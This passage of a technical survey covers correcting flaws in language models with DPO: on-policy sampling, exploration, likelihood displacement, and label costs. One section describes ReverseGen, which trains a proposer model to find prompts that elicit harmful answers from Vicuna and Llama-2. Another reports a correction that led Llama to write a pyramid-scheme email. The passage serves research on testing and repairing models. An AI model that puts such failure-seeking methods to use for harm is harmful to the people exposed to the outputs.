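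HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from new, unlabeled answers sampled from the model. If the delivery assistant began refusing requests, those samples would include refusals, and the penalty would lower their probability. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69.0 to 49.0. The method could help limit accidental changes during a correction, but it can't remove a flaw that the reference model already has, because the penalty keeps the model close to that reference.

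### How each round can improve the next

Kim and colleagues analyze the case where each round brings new labels. They assume that the trained model differs from the reference by a weighted sum of known features, such as an answer's length or whether it mentions nuts. Their measure of coverage, also called $C$, compares how much these features vary in the sampled answers with how much they would vary in the ideal model's answers. If $C = 50$, some feature varies up to 50 times as much in the ideal model's answers as in the samples, so the labels provide little information about that feature.

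In each round, DPO estimates the weights from a new batch of labeled samples. If the batch is large enough, the new weights are closer to the ideal ones. A model closer to the ideal also has better coverage, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. The error therefore shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

Offline DPO has no such feedback. In the worst case, it needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reduce the error in the weights to $\varepsilon$, while the on-policy version needs about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors, on-policy sampling needs about 43 times fewer labels, or 2,300 instead of 100,000 if $C$ is 1,000.

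This comparison leaves out part of the result. The full on-policy requirement is the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is now the greatest possible distance between the ideal weights and the reference. If $R$ is 10 and $C$ is 1,000, the two terms are 10,000 and about 4,600, so the saving is only tenfold. If $C$ is 100, both methods need about 10,000 labels. The large saving applies only when poor coverage is the main obstacle.

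The experiments fit the theory but don't test the label counts. On a summarization task, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO stalled and then got worse after its first pass through the data. But the on-policy model received new labels for every prompt in each round, five times as many in total as the offline model, which reused the labels from the first round. In a second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO.

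### Whether the assumptions fit a real flaw

Kim and colleagues assume that the judge's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. If the judge is biased, faster convergence only means that the trained model learns the bias sooner.

The proof assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution. On-policy sampling can improve the coverage of answers, but it doesn't add new prompts. The proof also requires every feature to vary by at least $\lambda$ under the ideal model, and the required batch size grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$. If a feature matters only in allergy questions, and these make up one prompt in a thousand, $\lambda$ can be no more than 0.001. If the prompts include no allergy questions, $\lambda$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

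The first batch must also be large enough to contain some information about the flaw. If 0.1% of answers are flawed and the developer samples two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the batch has about a 14% chance of containing no mixed pairs. The model would then start the second round having learned nothing directly about the flaw.

Kim and colleagues also keep the original reference model, because resetting it compounds the judge's preferences with every round. Huang and colleagues instead recommend resets. They study REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and prove that the model's coverage can collapse during training even while the average reward rises. This can happen when a common, fairly good answer gains probability faster than the best one. In their example, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to find the best answer, but training can make that number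 exponentially large. A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak enough to let the model improve. Frequent resets allow a stronger penalty in each round, which keeps the coverage from collapsing.

The two recommendations serve different goals, since Kim and colleagues want to match a particular distribution of answers and Huang and colleagues want the highest reward. Resets make more sense for a flaw that should never appear, such as suggesting nuts to someone with an allergy, while a fixed reference seems safer for a matter of degree, such as the length of answers. However, Huang and colleagues didn't analyze DPO itself, so it's unclear how often coverage collapses in DPO.

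### Methods that widen the search

The simplest way to find rarer answers is to change the instructions during sampling, as Soligo and colleagues did when they added reassuring sentences to Gemma's prompts. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports mixed results from adding behavioral instructions to test problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the instructions raised the share of problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved at least once from 51.2% to 54.4%, but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

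A more systematic approach is to reward the model for exploring. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary DPO can fail for a very long time if the reference model rarely gives the best answer, whether the data are offline, iterative or online. In their example, which has only two possible answers, online DPO may get no closer to the optimum during the first $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. With one pair per round, this is about 134,000 pairs for $\beta = 0.01$ but only 6 for $\beta = 0.05$, and the theorem doesn't apply for $\beta = 0.1$. The result is therefore a reason for caution when training with a weak KL penalty, but it has little bearing on many ordinary DPO runs.

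Their method, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. It pairs an answer from the current model with one from the reference model, and it adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ are the answers sampled from the reference model so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing the extra term lowers the probability of these answers, which leaves more probability for answers not yet sampled.

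After three rounds with a Llama-3-8B model, XPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues caution that results can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so this gap isn't strong evidence. A model from an earlier project, which used the best and worst of eight samples, reached 31.7% but required four times as many answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier exploration bonuses can fail to steer a model toward uncertain answers when there is a KL penalty. An exploration bonus also doesn't indicate which untried answers are good. If the good answer is very rare, writing it is probably easier than waiting for the model to find it.

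Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. In each round, half of the pairs come from the current model and half from a distribution of prompts and answers computed before training. They choose this distribution to minimize the greatest uncertainty about any answer's reward. The number of labels needed then no longer depends on $C$ and is about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. Unlike ordinary on-policy sampling, the method can give more weight to rare prompts. But the developer must know the relevant features and solve a separate optimization problem for every prompt. A language model's hidden representation has thousands of dimensions, so using it as the features could make $d$ very large. Kim and colleagues didn't test this sampler in their experiments.

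### Training a model to find the prompts

These methods mostly search for answers, so they don't help when the developer has never thought of the kind of prompt that triggers the flaw. ReverseGen, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, searches for prompts instead. It trains a second language model, the proposer, in four steps:

1. The proposer learns from a small set of examples to write prompts for a task.
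2. The target model answers the proposer's prompts, and an automatic check or another model marks each answer as a success or a failure.
3. DPO trains the proposer on pairs of prompts. The chosen prompt made the target fail, and the rejected one didn't. The researchers repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to three rounds.
4. The target model trains on the new prompts with good answers.

Before DPO training, 5.4% of the proposer's prompts produced harmful answers from Vicuna-7B. That share rose to 22.6%, 76.8% and 87.8% over three rounds of training. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had stronger safety training, the share rose from 0.5% to 8.5%, which is still a large gain for a developer looking for rare failures. However, the novelty score of the prompts against Llama-2 fell from 35.4 to 2.4, which suggests the proposer had begun to produce variations of prompts it had already seen.

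To repair Vicuna, Li and colleagues added a safety hint to the harmful prompts, collected the model's safe answers, and used them for supervised fine-tuning with the hint removed. Across three tests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 10.9% to 0.7%. Using prompts from a proposer that hadn't been trained on failures lowered the rate to 2.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more harmful prompts with safe answers, and the search for failures added a smaller gain. The search made little difference in mathematics, where the target model's GSM8K score rose from 79.9% to 80.9% with the search and to 81.4% without it. On a harder version of the test, the score was 0.3 points higher with the search.

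A developer could use the same prompts to build DPO pairs, but Li and colleagues reward the proposer for any prompt on which the target's single most likely answer fails, including prompts on which the target fails every time. For those prompts, sampling gives no good answer to pair with a bad one. The proposer should instead look for prompts on which the target fails about half the time, or the developer should get the good answers with a hint. ReverseGen also depends on a check that recognizes failures, so it can find new situations in which a known flaw appears but not a flaw that nobody has thought to check for.

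### An experiment to compare sampling and writing

Tajwar and colleagues' DPO experiments with rare answers covered only length and a toy problem. A more useful experiment would start with a DPO-trained model and a flaw that a program can detect, such as ignoring a stated allergy. Researchers could use supervised fine-tuning to make the flaw more or less common, as Clay and colleagues did with their quote. The resulting versions could show it in 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% of answers to allergy questions. Separately, researchers could vary the share of allergy questions among the training prompts from zero to 10%.

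The researchers would then correct each version in several ways, using the same number of labels and training steps each time. The first correction would use only the model's own samples. The second would pair the model's flawed answers with written good ones. The third would keep the sampled pairs but add prompts from a trained proposer. The researchers should also combine the proposer's prompts with written answers, to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers.

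They should measure the flaw by sampling answers to new allergy questions, including some in kinds of conversation that the training prompts don't cover. The rarest version of the flaw would take many samples to measure. With 100,000 answers, a flaw rate of 0.1% gives about 100 failures and a rate of 0.05% gives about 50, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart.

The main result would be a plot of the remaining flaw rate against the number of mixed pairs in the first batch. If sampled answers work as well as written ones above some number of mixed pairs, whatever the original flaw rate, a developer could choose between the two methods by sampling answers to a few hundred prompts and counting the mixed pairs. If written answers still work better when mixed pairs are plentiful, the model's own good answers must have some shortcoming other than being too few.

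## When new pairs make the flaw worse

Pairs that don't contrast a flawed answer with a good one can make a model worse. For example, training a model on two good answers to the same prompt can make it give bad answers more often.

The cause is likelihood displacement. DPO trains the model only to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely while a third answer, worse than either, becomes more likely.

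### How a third answer gains

An invented model with three possible answers shows how this works. The model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, and has an output vector for each word. A word's score is the inner product of its vector with $h$, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Let the output vectors be

$$\text{No} = (-1, 1), \qquad \text{Never} = (-2, 1), \qquad \text{Yes} = (1, 1)$$

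Suppose the developer wants the model to prefer No over Never, and trains only the hidden state. The gap between their scores grows fastest when the hidden state moves in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which is $(-1, 1) - (-2, 1) = (1, 0)$. The table shows the effect of moving the hidden state in that direction, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
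| (−1, 0) | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.693 |
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.644 |
| (1, 0) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.598 |

After training, the model usually answers "Yes", even though the loss fell and "No" went from 2.7 times less likely than "Never" to 2.7 times more likely. Moving away from "Never" also moved the model away from "No", because their vectors lie on the same side. The probability of "No" rose at first, to about 0.35, then fell while the loss kept falling.

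Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same reversal in real models. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

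Displacement isn't always harmful. Training Llama to prefer Yes over No cut the probability of Yes from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were variants such as a lowercase "yes". A shift toward the opposite answer can also be temporary. When OLMo was trained with IPO to prefer No over Never, the probability of Yes had risen by about 0.5 after 25 steps, but after 100 steps nearly all the probability was on lowercase "no".

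### A correction that backfired

Razin and colleagues then used an ordinary on-policy correction to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most such requests.

1. They sampled two answers from the model to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark.
2. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer.
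3. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.
4. They ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. One training prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. The two answers sampled from Llama were refusals in almost the same words, but after DPO, Llama wrote the email.

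For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. If Llama's samples included refusals at the same 74.4% rate, fewer than 9% of its pairs had one refusal and one harmful answer, and more than a fifth had two harmful answers, one of them marked as chosen. The refusal rate still fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, so those harmful chosen answers don't fully explain the result. Choosing between similar answers at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so a reward model that judged wording better would probably not have helped.

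Training only on pairs of harmful answers also lowered the refusal rate. This is harder to explain, since moving probability away from two harmful answers could equally have produced more refusals. The theory is better at predicting when a chosen answer will lose probability than which answers will gain it.

### Which pairs cause displacement

Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

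$$\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the two sums point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. A higher score means that lowering the rejected answer's probability is more likely to lower the chosen answer's too. The exact formula for the change in the chosen answer's probability weights each pair of tokens separately. These weights are mostly positive in practice, and CHES sets them all to one.

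To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. On UltraFeedback, the chosen answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Computing the scores requires only one pass through the data and no training.

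The score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one. Filtering by it would therefore favor pairs that teach a model to write more. The researchers avoid this by using the average hidden state of each answer instead of the sum:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}(y_c, y_r) = \langle \bar H_c, \bar H_r \rangle - \|\bar H_c\|^2$$

The corrections for the long-winded shop assistant all pair a short chosen answer with a long rejected one, so the original score would mark many of these pairs for removal.

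A rival explanation is the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland described in 2024. When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the fall in the chosen answers' probability late in training to this effect, which grows as the rejected answers become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that handle images and text, when the rejected answers are "easy negatives" that the model almost never gives.

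Razin and colleagues object that the original analysis of squeezing holds the hidden state fixed, and they prove that the chosen answer can't lose probability in that setting. In the three-word example, training the output vectors instead of the hidden state would raise the score of No, lower that of Never and leave Yes unchanged, so No could only gain probability. So squeezing can't be the whole explanation, but it may still contribute when the hidden state changes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives both causes for a related reinforcement learning method. Correct answers lose more probability when the wrong ones resemble them and when the wrong ones are already unlikely.

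### Filtering, supervised terms and better answers

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies for the failed correction. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Another was to add a supervised term to the loss, which penalizes the model when the chosen answer becomes less likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

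The last approach was to replace the model's own answers with human-labeled answers from a varied set of models. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers, in nats.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Human-labeled answers from varied models | +54.6 | +24.9 |
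| Least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three remedies prevented the fall in refusal rates. Filtering raised refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability. A loss of 27.7 nats makes an exact wording about a trillion times less likely, but the model can refuse in many other ways.

Filtering also worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Mixed pairs tended to have the lowest scores, so the filter probably worked largely by selecting them. A developer who can already check answers for the flaw could get much of the same benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs.

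The drawback is that most of the labels go unused. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, a method that tries to recover some of the information in them. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. It then combines the results into an update. This check is stricter than DPO's objective, which can improve even when both answers become less likely. ComPO improved on existing methods in tests with several model families, but those tests measured general quality, not the repair of a flaw.

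A model can lose other abilities even when training includes a supervised term and the chosen answers stay likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial filings, using a length-normalized form of DPO with a supervised term. The chosen answers kept about the same probability, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. Accuracy on one task that the pairs didn't cover, sorting questions into five categories, fell by 30 points. Yuan didn't run the training without the supervised term, so the experiment doesn't show whether the term reduced the damage.

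### Changing the loss

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL penalty behind DPO. It shows that the DPO loss also fits a problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, the best solution gives each answer in the dataset at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability.

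Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides each answer's implicit reward by $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If a chosen answer's probability falls to half its reference value, its implicit reward is twice as negative as in DPO, so the drop raises the loss more. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO produced less displacement than DPO and performed competitively with it.

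However, SquaredPO looks poorly suited to flaws that appear in nearly every answer, because correcting them means making very rare answers common. The chosen answer's contribution to the margin is proportional to $\log t / t$, where $t$ is the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This contribution peaks at $t = e$, so making the answer more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model increases the loss. The method can still protect a good answer that is already common.

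Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, use a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{d(y)}{2}\right)$$

The first part compares the two answers without the reference model, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. The second part penalizes each answer when its probability rises above or falls below its reference probability. Suan largely avoided displacement and came close to DPO's safety, with better answers and fewer unnecessary refusals.

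*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. It keeps the DPO loss but uses an optimizer that dampens these updates.

### When displacement does little harm

Cherednichenko and Klypa's results also limit what we can conclude from the failed refusal correction. They trained models from eight families, with up to 12 billion parameters, on a public safety dataset. In the Gemma-2 run whose probabilities they tracked, DPO sharply lowered the likelihood of the chosen answers. Yet across the models, DPO was among the safest methods they tested, though it lowered quality and led to more refusals of harmless requests.

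The different starting points may explain the different results. These models had received only supervised fine-tuning, and their pairs came from an existing dataset. Razin and colleagues started with models that already refused most requests, and built pairs from the models' own answers, which were similar to each other.

Harm also depends on how many good answers there are. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, because few answers are correct. The same should hold for an agent that must choose the right action. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on simulated customer-service tasks. The best way to choose a version of the model was to check whether the chosen answers had become more likely than under the reference model. The margin and the share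 of pairs ranked correctly were less informative. For refusals or conversation, a fall in the probability of the chosen answers is weaker evidence of harm, and the developer needs to sample answers to see what replaced them.

Sometimes the developer wants a third answer, different from both answers in the pair. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings before DPO and 81.1 after. It had learned to add headings, and it used far more than either answer in the pairs. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average hardly changed, at 6.1, so pairs without a relevant difference don't always do harm.

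The shop assistant's one-line answer became more likely in the same way when every pair preferred two paragraphs to four. Such an update could also shorten answers so much that they leave out the opening hours.

### Consequences for collecting pairs

Relabeling becomes riskier as the model improves. Once the flaw is rare, the model gives two good answers to most prompts, and a judge that must pick a winner will choose based on wording or tone. The correction data then consists mostly of pairs of similar answers, as it did for Llama's refusals. The developer can let the judge declare ties, discard those pairs, and stop collecting data this way when too few pairs have one flawed answer and one good one. A fixed quota of pairs per round would make the problem worse, because pairs of similar answers would fill it.

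Chosen and rejected answers also become more similar in iterative training. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the score gap between Llama-3.1-8B's chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold when the model judged its own answers. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that such training could do damage before the DPO gradient vanishes, while the answers are similar but still different enough to update the model.

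*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* addresses this problem by sampling answers from both the initial and the current model and using the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. It also trains a temporary model on the resulting pairs to supply higher-quality chosen answers. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training with a similar computing budget. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the method also did better than ordinary self-rewarding training.

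A developer could adapt this by saving flawed answers from the first round and using them as rejected answers in later rounds. *DRIFT* (2025) similarly pairs real answers that dissatisfied users with new samples from the current model. But old flawed answers can become easy negatives once the model has stopped giving them, so it would be sensible to drop each saved answer when its probability under the current model becomes very low.

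A weaker model can also supply the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers lowered the score to 62.7. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar result for a reasoning model. Further supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers hurt performance, but pairing those answers with deliberately worse ones made them useful for DPO. To correct a specific flaw, though, the weaker model's answers would need to show that flaw.

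Targeted pairs can avoid the problem, because the developer can make sure that every pair is mixed. But if the two answers differ as little as possible, as advised, the model may represent them in nearly the same way, which can cause displacement. This could happen with "Your parcel should arrive on Tuesday" and "Your parcel will definitely arrive on Tuesday", even though the pair isolates the flaw well. Edit distance didn't predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests, so a small edit isn't necessarily dangerous. The developer can compute length-normalized CHES scores before training, rewrite the pairs whose answers are most similar by that measure, and add a supervised term to the loss if rewriting them would introduce other differences.

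A separate preference model can learn from similar answers without displacement, because it can raise one answer's score without lowering another's. Displacement returns when DPO trains on that model's labels, especially if the labels turn tiny differences in score into definite winners. Using probabilities instead, as DP3O does, could help. If the preference model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being better, and the original label has no weight, the target margin is zero and the pair has no effect at the start of training.

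Using the preference model for reinforcement learning instead of DPO doesn't necessarily avoid displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) studies GRPO, a method that compares several new answers to each prompt. Even though the answers came from the current model, the correct ones often gained very little probability or lost some, because lowering the probability of incorrect answers also lowered theirs.

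## What new labels cost, and whether choosing them carefully helps

Some remedies for likelihood displacement waste labels. Razin and colleagues' filter kept only 5% of the pairs, and at that rate a developer pays for 20 labels for every one used in training. Active selection is meant to avoid this waste by choosing which pairs to label. Its value depends on how much of a round's cost comes from labels.

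### What a round costs

In iterative DPO, the developer pays to generate answers, label them, train the model and retest it in every round, because each update changes the model's answers. Test prompts, the judge's instructions and automatic checks are mostly one-time costs. A separate preference model also makes much of the human labeling a one-time cost.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) told paid workers to spend 30 to 60 seconds comparing two answers, so 10,000 comparisons would take 83 to 167 hours. Workers had one to two minutes to write an answer, about twice as long as for a comparison. The researchers deliberately kept these times short to produce mistakes, so careful labels would take longer.

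In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that one cycle of sampling answers and training on them took 8.95 seconds on an H200 processor. If each cycle covers 64 pairs, as their batch size suggests, 10,000 pairs take about 23 minutes. Their models were small, and a large one would take far longer.

The table shows a budget for one round, based on these figures. The assumed prices are $20 an hour for workers, $4 an hour for the processor and $2 per million tokens for a language model that judges answers. The model reads each pair in both orders, at 1,000 tokens per reading. The retest covers 3,000 answers, each taking 30 seconds for a worker or 500 tokens for the model.

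| Part of the round | Amount | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers and training | 23 minutes | $2 |
| Labeling by people | 83–167 hours | $1,670–$3,330 |
| Labeling by a language model | 20 million tokens | $40 |
| Retesting by people | 25 hours | $500 |
| Retesting by a language model | 1.5 million tokens | $3 |

The retest is this large because rare flaws are hard to rule out. If none of 3,000 answers to new allergy questions shows the flaw, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.1%. Retesting can need more judgments than labeling. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues labeled 128 pairs per round but used 1,024 prompts for each test, which they skipped in some rounds to save money.

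A cheaper judge may not be worth the savings, because its labels can be much less reliable. When Muldrew and colleagues had language models label 50 pairs twice, GPT-4 gave the same label more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. If a judge's errors are independent, 60% agreement means that about 72% of its labels are right, and 90% agreement means about 95% are. Both models are old, but labeling a small sample twice is still an inexpensive way to test a judge.

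For a rare flaw, the price per label matters less than the share of labels that are useful. The recipe assistant's 10,000 pairs from ordinary traffic included only about 100 mixed pairs on allergies, so human judges would spend 50 to 100 minutes to get each useful pair. If every prompt were an allergy question, half the pairs would be mixed, and each useful pair would take one to two minutes.

### Two opposite rules from 2024

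Active selection uses the current model to predict which pairs would teach it most, and pays only for those labels. Muldrew and colleagues proposed the following procedure for DPO:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt and estimate the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are:
$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$
Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
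2. Generate two answers to each of these prompts and calculate the difference in their implicit rewards, $|\hat r(x, y_1) - \hat r(x, y_2)|$.
3. Label the 128 pairs with the largest differences.
4. Retrain the original model on all the labels collected so far, and repeat.

The method aims to find pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly, since these have the largest weights in the DPO loss. With a 774-million-parameter model that completed film reviews, 512 selected labels produced an 89% win rate against the starting model, while 768 random labels produced 88%, so selection achieved a similar result with about a third fewer labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the gain was smaller and the entropy step made no clear difference.

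Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, recommend the opposite, labeling the pairs with the smallest differences in implicit reward. They started with a Llama-3-8B model already trained with offline DPO, sampled eight answers per prompt and compared all 28 possible pairs. Choosing the pairs with the smallest differences worked better than choosing at random, and choosing those with the largest worked worse. Over three rounds, the model trained on small-difference pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs got worse in the last round.

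The weights in the DPO loss help explain the disagreement. A pair with a large difference gets a high weight only when the model ranks it wrongly, so these pairs have a higher average weight than pairs with small differences only if the model ranks more than half of them wrongly. That could happen early in training, but Yang and colleagues' model already ranked 63% of its largest-difference pairs correctly.

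The better rule for a flawed model may depend on where the flaw came from. If the shop assistant learned to ramble from biased labels, its implicit rewards should be much higher for long answers than for short ones, and selecting pairs with large differences could expose this. If the recipe assistant never trained on allergy questions, its implicit rewards for the two answers may be close together, so selecting small differences could work better. Neither rule works if the developer has just reset the reference model, because every implicit reward is zero. Muldrew and colleagues saw no benefit from selection in their first batch for this reason. A developer who resets the reference should keep the old one for choosing pairs.

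Yang and colleagues also tested how to divide a budget among three rounds. They argue for spending more at the start, because the model from each round generates the data for the next. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by the reward model that supplied the labels and by GPT-4.

| Prompts per round | Reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1 | 12.1 |
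| 10,000 each time | 19.6 | 13.1 |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

A small first round seems to be a mistake, but the difference between an even split and a large first round is too small to matter. When correcting a flaw, the retest may show that the first pairs missed the cause, which is a reason to hold back some of the budget.

### Choosing pairs unlike the earlier ones

A high-scoring pair may teach the model nothing new if 50 pairs like it already have labels. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, address this by looking at how each pair would change the model's weights. Let $g$ be the difference between the gradients of the two answers' implicit rewards. The method labels the pair with the highest value of

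$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

where the matrix $V$ adds up $gg^\top$ over the pairs already selected. The score is low if the pair would move the weights in directions that earlier pairs have covered. After each choice, the method updates $V$, so that even pairs in the same batch differ from each other. To keep the calculation manageable, it compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also scales the gradients to equal length, because otherwise the length of the answers would influence the choice.

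In each round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 candidate pairs and labeled 50. They tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on summaries and long answers to questions. Pairs chosen by *ActiveDPO* generally led to higher-scoring answers than pairs chosen at random or by Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which did worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. However, for each task, the same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods perform more alike on larger models and noisier data.

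They argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because human labels cost much more. Another of their experiments suggests that a good selection for one model may not suit another. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two datasets and trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One preference dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Old preference pairs may therefore be less useful when a developer reuses them to correct a later model.

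### Random choice is hard to beat

Oh and colleagues tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule on more recent models and much more data. They ran online DPO on 10,000 pairs at a time, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The judges were three open reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

With GPT-5 judges, random choice produced a higher average win rate than careful selection in all six settings. With the open reward models, careful selection was ahead in 10 of 21 settings, about what chance would give. The table shows some of the results, averaged over random seeds. Win rates are against the model before DPO, and the last two columns give the percentage-point change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

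| Judge, model and task | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, general | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| DeBERTa, Gemma-2B, harmlessness | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Beaver, Gemma-2B, harmlessness | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B, general | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
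| Skywork, Gemma-2B, general | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.63 | −9.40 |

With GPT-5 as judge, DPO on carefully selected data did not improve Qwen2.5-7B. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection works well because samples from the current model are already informative enough.

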